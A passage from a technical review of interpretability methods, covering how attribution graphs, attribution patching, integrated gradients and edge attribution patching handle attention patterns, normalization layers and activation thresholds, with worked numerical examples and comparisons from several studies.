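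That last result is intentional. The temperature adjustment is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together, whereas activation patching on one key measures the effect of changing one. Recomputing the softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives the right change in the attention weights for every row of the table, including the last. The two corrections would therefore give different results for a redundant key, and the temperature-adjusted score would count as a false positive if activation patching is the reference.

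Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between joint and individual effects depends on the causal question. The joint effect is relevant if an upstream change would affect all of the redundant scores, and otherwise the individual effect is. Their method always assumes that the change would affect all of them, an assumption they call naive. Their choice of 2 as the temperature also has little theoretical basis. They picked it using one Gemma model on two datasets, and a later sweep found that the best value varied by model and dataset. Removing the temperature step from their full method made some of its faithfulness scores worse and others slightly better. Self-repair may therefore be widespread without being the main source of error in ordinary gradient scores.

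### What a fixed pattern leaves out of a graph

The frozen column in the table is zero in every row. An attribution graph omits the effect of a changing attention pattern, however small the patch and whether or not the softmax is saturated. Two prompts from Kamath and colleagues show how this omission affects a researcher's reading of a graph.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a model repeats whatever followed the same word earlier in the text. The original attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" output. This edge correctly shows that the model copied the name from there. But the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

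The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly answers "B", and the main edge in the graph runs from "B" features on the letter B to the "B" output. The graph omits the computation that selected that letter, which is where the model used its information about the war. If the question were about the American Civil War, with the same letters and dates, the right answer would be C, but a graph made for the first question would still have the head reading from B.

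Kamath and colleagues, several of whom helped develop attribution graphs, say that on many prompts this missing information "renders attribution graphs useless".

### Explaining the scores with pairs of features

Their response is to explain the attention scores separately. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the querying position and the position it might attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

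score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (d_fᵀ W_QK d_g) + terms with a bias or an error

Here a_f and d_f are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, and a_g and d_g are those of a feature on the key side. The terms add up to the score. If the model normalizes the stream first, the method uses a linear version of that step. For example, if a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and their directions give 0.5 when combined through W_QK, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Deleting the key feature while leaving the query unchanged removes exactly this contribution and those of the key feature's other pairs.

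A model has too many heads to do this for every one, so Kamath and colleagues examine only the heads that contribute most to an edge in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", this reveals a two-stage mechanism. First, some heads at "Sally" attend to the previous word, mainly because "first name" features on the query side match features on the key side for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads copy the information that the name belongs to an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

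To test this, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those features entered the attention scores of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. Because the intervention did not change the values, the original graph would predict no effect, so this is a false negative for the frozen estimate. A validation test that also held the attention patterns constant could not have revealed it.

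They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. They always have some tendency to attend to correct answers, and it is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Reducing these features on B and adding them to A or C shifted Haiku's answer accordingly.

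The method also gave Kamath and colleagues an unexpected result about how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but if the prompt has "red" instead, it answers "No". In both cases, the graph shows information flowing from fairly similar features on "banana", with no obvious reason for the different answers. Different heads carried the information in each case. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. The colour acts through the query, and a graph with fixed attention patterns leaves out that effect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

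The decomposition still leaves a lot out. The most important omission here is that it explains attention scores but not attention weights. In the two-position example, a fall of 10 in the first score changes its weight by −0.987 if the score starts at 5, but by only −0.007 if it starts at 15. So a pair of features can contribute a great deal to a score and have almost no influence on where the head attends. Because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on every position's score, a full explanation also has to include why the head didn't attend somewhere else. The method calculates negative contributions and scores for the other positions, but researchers have to look through them by hand to find the important ones.

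Another gap is the effect of position on attention scores. Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key transformation according to where the two tokens are, so part of the score doesn't come from the residual stream. This could matter for induction, for example when a text mentions several aunts and the model may need to pick the most recent one, but Kamath and colleagues leave that question open.

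Error terms also limit what the method can explain. In the World War II example, the "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. With this method, a researcher can see that the model attended to B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognized the right date.

### When fixed patterns do little harm

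A head's attention scores don't depend on its value vectors, so holding its attention pattern constant is exact when patching one of those vectors. An error can come only from holding the patterns of later heads constant.

There is also evidence that freezing all the later attention patterns often introduces little error. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). They copied the entire residual stream at one position and layer from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the second prompt's answer. They then repeated the patch with every attention pattern from that point onwards fixed at its value in the unpatched run. The MLPs and normalization steps could still respond, so the experiment isolates the effect of freezing attention.

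When the attention patterns were frozen, 90% of the effect remained, summed over 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer. The experiments covered 78 tasks, 29 of them from CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others included more tests of agreement, words like "ever" that need a negative such as "no", the sentiment of short reviews, facts such as which language people speak in a city, and the indirect-object task.

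This result is strong evidence that frozen attention is not always a bad approximation. It probably reflects how such prompt pairs are built. If one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one, the subject is in the same position in both, so a head that attends to that position can use the same pattern. The patch changes what the head reads there but not where it attends. In the multiple-choice example, by contrast, the letters stay the same when the question changes, and the model has to attend to a different position.

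The 90% figure is also a total over all tasks and locations, so it could hide large losses on a few tasks that depend mostly on attention. Some of the patches were at the final position, where a change can reach the output through the residual stream without passing through attention. Including these patches understates the error that freezing attention patterns causes when information still has to move between positions.

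In the same experiments, Tanyel and Ayvaz got a different result with distributed alignment search, which learns a single direction in the residual stream and patches only the part of the state along it. Freezing attention removed 39% of the method's summed effect, and removed more on tests of negative polarity than on tests of agreement. In one film-review example, patching the learned direction at the verb moved the output 86% of the way to the other answer, but only 9% of the way with attention frozen. Copying the whole state at the same place moved it about 9% of the way even with attention free. The learned direction worked mostly by making later heads attend more to the verb, which the ordinary difference between the two prompts hardly did.

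Whether a frozen pattern is a good approximation therefore depends on both the task and the intervention. Researchers often test attribution graphs by pushing a single feature well beyond its usual range. Such a push may resemble a learned direction more than a whole-state patch. If so, the 90% figure is too optimistic for it.

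## Normalization layers: differentiated or held constant

In the experiment that froze later attention patterns, the normalization layers could still respond to each patch. An attribution graph leaves out this response as well as changes in attention patterns. Gradient attribution and attribution patching estimate the normalization layers' response from its derivative.

Once LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, both LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide a vector by its length, up to a constant factor and a tiny number ε that prevents division by zero. The nonlinear part is therefore

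f(x) = x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Let u = x/‖x‖ be the direction of x. If x changes by a small δ, its length changes by about u·δ, and the quotient rule gives the tangent estimate

Δf ≈ δ/‖x‖ − x(u·δ)/‖x‖² = (δ − (u·δ)u) / ‖x‖

The term (u·δ)u is the part of δ that lies along x. The derivative subtracts this part and divides the rest by ‖x‖. If δ is a multiple of x, nothing is left, so the derivative correctly shows that scaling the whole vector has no first-order effect. The frozen estimate, δ/‖x‖, keeps the part along x, so it wrongly implies that doubling the vector doubles the output.

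For example, x = (3, 4) has length 5 and a normalized output of (0.6, 0.8). Each pair in the table gives the change in the first output, then the change in the second.

| New vector | True change | Tangent | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | +0.40, −0.80 | +0.38, −0.29 | 0, −0.80 |
| (3, 40) | −0.53, +0.20 | −3.46, +2.59 | 0, +7.20 |
| (6, 8) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.60, +0.80 |
| (−1, 7) | −0.74, +0.19 | −0.80, +0.60 | −0.80, +0.60 |

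Deleting the 4 shortens the vector from 5 to 3, so the first output rises by 0.40 although the first entry is still 3. The tangent estimate predicts nearly all of this rise, while the frozen estimate predicts no change. Raising the 4 to 40 lowers the first output by 0.53. The frozen estimate is 0, but the tangent estimate of −3.46 is much further off. It would put the first output at −2.86, which is impossible because no entry of a normalized vector can be below −1.

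The better estimate can also depend on the output. For the deletion, the frozen estimate gives the fall in the second output exactly, while the tangent estimate gives only about a third of it.

The change to (−1, 7) is perpendicular to x, so u·δ is zero and the two estimates are identical. Neither accounts for the increase in the vector's length, so both overstate the change in each output.

### Small patches and whole residual streams

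What counts as a small patch at a normalization layer depends on the length of the residual stream. As Nanda points out, unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so most small patches barely affect the denominator. A perpendicular patch with 5% of the stream's length makes the stream about 0.1% longer, while one as long as the stream makes it 41% longer. Whether the denominator is differentiated or held constant, the estimate assumes no change in length, which is harmless for the small patch but not for the large one.

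A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, especially in later layers. Every layer adds to the stream, and if the additions are roughly perpendicular and of similar size, the stream's length grows with the square root of their number. One output would then be half the length of the stream after four additions and a tenth after a hundred.

The stream's length also varies a lot between positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the stream's length at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the length at other positions. A patch of length 100 would be 20% of the stream's length before that jump and less than 3% after it.

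Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Even the bad estimates gave a rough picture of where the information was. Nanda had expected residual stream estimates to be almost perfect near the final layer, because little computation remains between there and the logits. They weren't, and Nanda blamed LayerNorm.

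The derivative shows how this could happen. Suppose a patch replaces the whole stream just before the final normalization. Let M and M′ be the logit differences before and after, k the new length divided by the old, and c the cosine of the angle between the two streams. Leaving out constant bias terms, the changes are:

true: M′ − M  
tangent: k(M′ − cM)  
frozen: kM′ − M

If the two streams have the same length, the frozen estimate is exact, but the tangent estimate is exact only if the streams also point the same way or M is zero. For example, if M goes from −3.5 to 3.5 with k = 1 and c = 0.5, the true change is 7, but the tangent estimate is 5.25 because it includes all of the new stream's contribution and only half of the change from removing the old one's. Prompts that differ in one name probably produce streams of similar length, so freezing the final denominator should work well for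 patches between them.

Nanda's results have possible explanations besides LayerNorm, though. Patching a whole residual stream changes many features at once, which can also change how they interact in later layers. The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to act partly as an extension of the token embedding, and Nanda doubts that a straight line between two tokens' embeddings has much meaning within the model.

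### The case for freezing

When an experimenter removes a head's output, the stream usually gets shorter and the final normalization makes everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the correct token's logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where S and S′ are the denominators before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning its contribution to the logit without passing through later components. The formula applies to a head with no attention or MLP layers after it.

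A small change in the denominator can matter a lot because it rescales the entire logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit loses 0.51 from the head but gains 0.30 from the rescaling, a net change of −0.21. The frozen estimate is −0.5. The measured effect is less than half the size of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

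The same calculation suggests that a logit difference is less vulnerable. If the head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.5, the rescaling adds back only 0.07, for a net change of −0.44.

Rushing and Nanda checked whether ablating a head shrinks the normalization denominator. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduced the denominator on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros reduced it on all of them. Their explanation is that a head that strongly supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, while its replacement doesn't. Zeroing another head's output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. This head was in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so only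 the normalization could have compensated.

Their figure of about 30% for rescaling is a rough indication. It is the average, across tokens, of the share of a head's direct effect that rescaling offsets. They limited each share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were often extreme. They regard this compensation as a side effect of how ablation works and suggest freezing LayerNorm during the ablation. This would change the reference effect as well as the estimate. If the reference experiment also froze the final denominator, the frozen estimate of a direct effect would be exact.

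An older argument for freezing is that it preserves the sum of the scores. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) wanted the scores entering each layer to have the same sum as the scores leaving it. They proved that gradient times input through LayerNorm keeps only a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the total, where Var is the variance of the entries. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 is left. As a simpler example, suppose x = (3, 4) is divided by its length, 5, and the metric is the first output, 0.6. Gradient times input gives scores of +0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Freezing the denominator gives 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

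Ali and colleagues therefore proposed treating the denominator as a constant on the backward pass. They tested this on nine classification datasets, seven of them text. In one test, they started with a blank input, added back the highest-scoring parts first and measured how quickly the model's probability for the correct class rose. Freezing only the denominators improved the results on every dataset. On one set of movie reviews, it raised the score from 0.847 to 0.907, while freezing only the attention patterns raised it to 0.855. Results also improved on all nine datasets in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring parts first.

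Results on newer language models are more mixed. The full method of Edin and colleagues freezes the denominators and also adjusts the softmax. Removing the freeze usually made the scores worse at identifying the words a prediction depended on. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a question-answering dataset, the measured effect of removing the top-ranked words fell from 0.69 to 0.36. But on Qwen-2.5 3B, this measure improved without the freeze on five of six datasets and stayed the same on the sixth.

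These tests add or remove many words together, so they don't show that freezing better predicts the effect of patching one component. Zhang and Wang tested the full method of Edin and colleagues against activation patching on individual heads, and it did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This result isn't clear evidence against freezing, because the method also changes the gradients through the softmax and products.

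### When the model uses the denominator

The main objection to freezing the normalization denominator is that removing a component does change the rescaling. If removing a head changes a logit by only −0.21, then −0.21 is the effect of removing it, even if that doesn't show what the head contributed. Nanda considers a constant denominator principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does.

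There is evidence that models use the normalization scale. Researchers have found "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 models, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons have little direct effect on the prediction. But their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident.

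The vector (3, 4) can model this, with the 3 as evidence for an answer and the 4 as a confidence neuron's output. A frozen estimate of the neuron's effect on the first output is always zero. A tangent estimate depends on the direction of the patch. Starting from (3, 4), it predicts nearly all of the effect of switching the neuron off. Starting from (3, 0), the slope is zero, so it gives the same false negative as the frozen estimate, predicting no effect from switching the neuron on when the first output would fall by 0.40.

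*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium by replacing each one's activation with its average. This made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on a version whose normalization used constant denominators. The modified model was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that the loss of these neurons only partly explains this. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

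### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The main experiment in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed this nonlinearity from all four sizes of GPT-2. The researchers replaced each denominator with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, so they changed one normalization layer at a time and fine-tuned in between, for a total of 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. An extra training penalty kept the residual stream's length similar across positions.

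On a filtered set of general text, the finished models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning didn't close this gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit. On the unfiltered set, the largest model did very badly on a few sequences.

With these models, the researchers could measure how much error LayerNorm causes in two methods. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect by dividing its output by the final LayerNorm denominator, frozen at its recorded value, and multiplying the result by the unembedding. For every head in GPT-2 small, the researchers compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalization, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

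In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control with LayerNorm and 0% in the model without LayerNorm, where it had to be zero because nothing nonlinear remains between the final stream and the logits. The 49% is more informative, because it comes from freezing just one denominator. It may be higher than the error for a typical patch, because subtracting a head's entire output tends to change the stream's length more than swapping in its output from a similar prompt, and because the experiment used the logit of a single token instead of a logit difference.

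Removing LayerNorm did not clearly make attribution patching more accurate. The researchers patched the residual stream, where they expected LayerNorm to cause the most error, before each layer of GPT-2 small on 480 indirect-object prompts. The total error in the fine-tuned control minus the total error in the model without LayerNorm averaged −0.026 across layers (standard deviation 0.082), so errors were slightly larger on average without LayerNorm. The researchers conclude that the errors probably come mostly from other nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang likewise treat LayerNorm as nearly linear in normal operation, though they don't test it separately.

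This is fairly strong evidence against LayerNorm as the main cause of the residual-stream errors that Nanda found, at least on this task. LayerNorm could still cause some error, because if its error partly cancelled errors from attention or the MLPs, removing it could leave the total about the same. Fine-tuning also changed other parts of the model. For example, the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. The test also didn't isolate the final normalization, because every patch still had to pass through at least one layer of attention and MLP.

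The two results are compatible because they concern different approximations and different interventions. The 49% error comes from an experiment on direct logit attribution, which freezes the denominator, and that experiment removed a head's output altogether. Attribution patching differentiates through the denominator, and the experiment that found no improvement replaced a whole stream with one from a similar prompt. An attribution graph's edges into the logits use the same frozen final denominator as direct logit attribution, so the 49% error is more relevant to them than the attribution patching result, particularly when a researcher tests the graph by deleting a feature.

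## Activation functions and feature thresholds

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 didn't clearly make attribution patching more accurate, so attention and the MLPs' activation functions are likelier sources of its errors. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable network to show how an activation function can mislead a gradient:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

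The function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Moving x from 0 to 2 therefore raises f by 1. The slope at x = 0 is 1, so the tangent estimate for this move is 2. The slope at x = 2 is 0, so the estimate for the move back is 0, while the actual change is −1.

Gradient times input also gives x = 2 a score of 0, although setting x to zero would lower f from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method based on the slope at a single point has this weakness.

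### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between two points. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the exact change in output. The path from 2 back to 0 gives −1, which is also exact.

For a function F with several inputs, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score for input i is

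IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to the total change:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It means that if only one input differs between x and x′, that input's score equals the whole change in the output.

Scores can satisfy completeness without each one matching the effect of an intervention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that relevance patching satisfies a similar property without averaging along a path, as long as it halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two branches. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 3, so the total is correct, but setting either factor to zero would reduce the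 product by 6.

The completeness proof also requires F to be continuous, which rules out the JumpReLU used in many transcoders. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and its pre-activation rises from 0 to 2. Its output also rises from 0 to 2, but half of that rise is a jump at the threshold. The slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrated gradients leaves out the jump and gives 1 instead of 2.

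In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the slope at a few points. For f, the slopes at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of 0.8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the slope in the middle of each step instead of at the end. When the slope is smooth, this makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps, but the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

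### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. With e and e′ as the clean and corrupted embeddings and m as the number of steps, the score for an edge is

score(u→v) = (u′ − u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂M/∂(input of v) at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

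where k runs from 1 to m. They use five steps, so the method needs five backward passes for the whole model.

Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. Ordinary edge attribution patching fails with this metric because the divergence has zero slope at the clean prompt. Near that prompt, the divergence behaves roughly like t², where t is the distance from the prompt. The slope of t² is zero at t = 0, but it averages 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, which is the correct total change. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that KL divergence is attractive because researchers often use it to evaluate the finished circuit.

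In the edge version, completeness isn't guaranteed for components inside the model. Blending moves the embeddings in a straight line, but later activations can follow a curve. Suppose an embedding e moves from 0 to 1, an internal activation is u = e², and the metric is M = u². Then u also moves from 0 to 1, and M changes by 1. The slope of M with respect to u is 2u, or 2e², which averages 2/3 along the path, so the estimate approaches 2/3 rather than 1 as the number of steps grows.

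Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its components. They selected a circuit of high-scoring edges, gave all the other edges their corrupted activations and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They scaled this measure, called faithfulness, so that 1 is the full model's performance on clean inputs and 0 is its performance on corrupted inputs.

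Integrated gradients produced circuits at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching. The difference was large on subject-verb agreement, where the ordinary method's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. This was partly because the ordinary method missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the model needs for the task. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the researchers' procedure removed them.

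However, Hanna and colleagues found that the new scores were barely more accurate as estimates of activation patching. The average error per edge was usually smaller, but only by a tiny fraction of the error itself. Over all edges, the new ranking agreed less well with the ranking from activation patching than the old one did, and it agreed better only for roughly the top 50 edges. Averaging the gradients of just the clean and corrupted runs worked about as well on every task except subject-verb agreement. The main benefit therefore seems to be finding a few crucial edges whose slope on the clean prompt is misleading.

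A circuit's faithfulness is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate. On a task of naming a word's category, the KL version found a fully faithful circuit, but circuits built from actual activation patching scores were less faithful.

### Choosing a path around flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that the slope for one edge on the indirect-object task was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. With only five steps, some of the sampled points fall in these flat regions and contribute almost nothing.

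The method uses a different path for the activation. At each step, the activation moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. The method then averages the gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

On GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of edges left out of the circuit, the results were:

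| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, greater-than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| With integrated gradients | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with an end year later than the start year. The improvement on the indirect-object task is substantial, but it doesn't show that avoiding flat regions makes the estimates more accurate. Flat regions are part of the path, so leaving them out can introduce an error. For f, sampling only the steep half between 0 and 1 gives an average slope of 1 and an estimate of 2, twice the true change.

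A curved path can satisfy completeness if the method multiplies each slope by the small step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average slope by the total difference, so its scores don't have this guarantee. It also uses the gradient to set the path's direction. The gradient of f is exactly zero at x = 2, so the method couldn't take its first step from there. Real models are smoother, and their gradients are rarely exactly zero.

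Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, even though more steps should approximate the integral more accurately. They suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted activation. The method may be better understood as a way to select edges than to measure their effects.

### Moving one component or all of them

Integrated gradients can also disagree with activation patching because it changes all the inputs at once. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), which equals a − ReLU(a − b). The baseline is a = 0 and b = 0, and the input is a = 1 and b = 3.

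Along the straight path between them, a is always smaller than b, so only a affects the output. Integrated gradients therefore assigns the full score of 1 to a and 0 to b. But replacing b with 0 while leaving a at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Judged by activation patching, the score for b is a false negative, and using more integration steps wouldn't fix it.

A path that moves only b does give the right answer. As b falls from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 until b reaches 1, and 1 after that. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in b, −3, gives −1.

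Zhang and Wang use single-component paths like this as their integrated-gradients baseline for attention heads. With enough steps, the result equals the activation patching effect. But each head needs its own path, so using ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, compared with ten for a ten-step joint path. The joint path measures each component's contribution when the whole input changes, including the effects of other components changing at the same time. This may partly explain why the edge version finds more faithful circuits even though its estimates of individual patching effects aren't much better.

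### Neurons before and after activation

Researchers can patch an MLP neuron before or after its activation function f. They can replace the pre-activation z with its value z′ from another prompt, or replace the output f(z) with f(z′). Either way, the neuron passes f(z′) to the rest of the model, so the two interventions have the same reference effect.

The attribution patching estimates are different. If g is the slope of the metric M with respect to the neuron's output, they are:

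before activation: g · f′(z) · (z′ − z)  
after activation: g · (f(z′) − f(z))

The first estimate extends a tangent to the activation function, while the second uses the true change in the neuron's output. For GELU, moving z from −2 to 2 raises the output by 2.0, but the function slopes slightly downwards at −2, so the tangent estimate is a fall of 0.34.

This makes the comparison a clean test of a single nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error of attribution patching in two Pythia models that use GELU:

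| Model | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

The comparison is better matched in the larger model, which has 27,393 measurements both before and after activation. The smaller model has 5,871 before and 2,943 after. In the corrupted prompts, a random token replaced one of the original tokens, which could move pre-activations further than a similar word would. The 35% may therefore be too high for carefully matched prompts.

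Zhang and Wang nevertheless conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the local activation function. Part of their evidence is that correcting for local curvature with ½f″(z)δ² made the estimates much worse. But this formula gives a change in the neuron's output and must be multiplied by g to give a change in M, so the correction's failure is weak evidence against the local activation function as the cause.

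The conclusion is more convincing for attention heads than for neurons. A head's output has no activation function of its own, so any error in the estimate must come from later parts of the model. For neurons patched before the activation function, that function is probably the main cause of error, since the error is much smaller when they are patched after it.

Patching a neuron's output avoids this error in that neuron's score. It doesn't help with the score of an earlier component, because the gradient still passes through the activation functions of every MLP between that component and the model's output.

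### Thresholds in attribution graphs

The transcoder features in an attribution graph have their own activation function. A feature's pre-activation is linear in its inputs, but its output isn't, because the output is zero when the pre-activation is below the threshold.

Yang and colleagues describe the ReLUs in their graphs as frozen too. Freezing whether a ReLU is on or off gives the same straight line as differentiating it, which is not true of freezing attention or normalization.

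Thresholds let features compute things that a sum can't. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Suppose each digit contributes 3 to such a feature, which has a JumpReLU threshold of 4. Together they give it an activation of 6. Removing either digit leaves a pre-activation of 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 6 to 0. The edge from that digit has a weight of 3, which understates the effect by half.

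Ameisen and colleagues use the linearity of pre-activations to explain why these intermediate features are needed. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and each number makes a fixed contribution to its pre-activation. The pre-activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 then add up to the same positive total as those for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature computed in a single step from the separate numbers therefore cannot be active for every sum of 5 and no other sum, so the transcoder first needs features for particular combinations of numbers.

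A feature below its threshold has no node in the graph by default. In an invented example, a feature for declining to answer receives +4 because the user asked a question and −5 from a feature for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is −1, so a ReLU gives it an activation of 0. If an experimenter removes the familiar-name feature, the pre-activation rises to 4 and the feature switches on. If each unit of its activation lowers the answer's logit by 2, the logit falls by 8. The graph for the original prompt omits this route, which implies that the effect through it is 0.

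If a researcher added the missing feature to the graph by hand, its incoming edges of +4 and −5 would show what was keeping it inactive. Its outgoing edge would still be 0, because an edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. The function f has the same structure, since x suppresses the unit ReLU(1 − x), which lowers the output when it is on.

### The "can't answer" features

Anthropic's researchers found a real case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. Features for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain a hallucination, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the default graph leaves them out.

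Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect which ones matter. But they have tens of millions to choose from, and having to guess in advance removes much of the benefit of a method meant for open-ended exploration.

Comparing a pair of prompts can reveal a suppressed feature if the researcher looks at features active on at least one of them. For example, with one prompt about Michael Jordan and another about the invented "Michael Batkin", a "can't answer" feature that is off for Jordan can show up because it is on for Batkin. This works well when the researcher knows which prompts to compare, but it can't find a suppressed feature that stays off on both.

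They also suggest ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that switch on. This wouldn't need a second prompt, but removing one feature at a time could miss features with more than one inhibitor. If a second familiar-name feature also contributed −5 in the invented example, the pre-activation would be −6. Removing either inhibitor would raise it only to −1, and the feature would stay off.

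Combining information from many prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Features have fixed connections through the residual stream, but many of these connections have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the connection V_ij from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often and how strongly both are active:

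V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the activations and E is the average over many prompts. If feature i always switches feature j off, they are never active together and the result is zero. The filter therefore removes the strongest inhibitory connections along with the irrelevant ones.

### Flat slopes and missing nodes

Gradients miss effects in flat regions, while attribution graphs leave out units that are off. With a ReLU, both methods can miss the same units, because the slope is zero whenever a unit is off. The difference is clearest in attribution patching on the transcoder's features, with the numbers from the invented example. The familiar-name feature is the source, and the feature for declining to answer is the target.

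| Starting prompt | Change to the source | True change in target | Attribution patching | Default graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name: source on, target off | switch it off | +4 | 0 | no edge |
| Unfamiliar name: source off, target on | switch it on | −4 | −5 | no edge |

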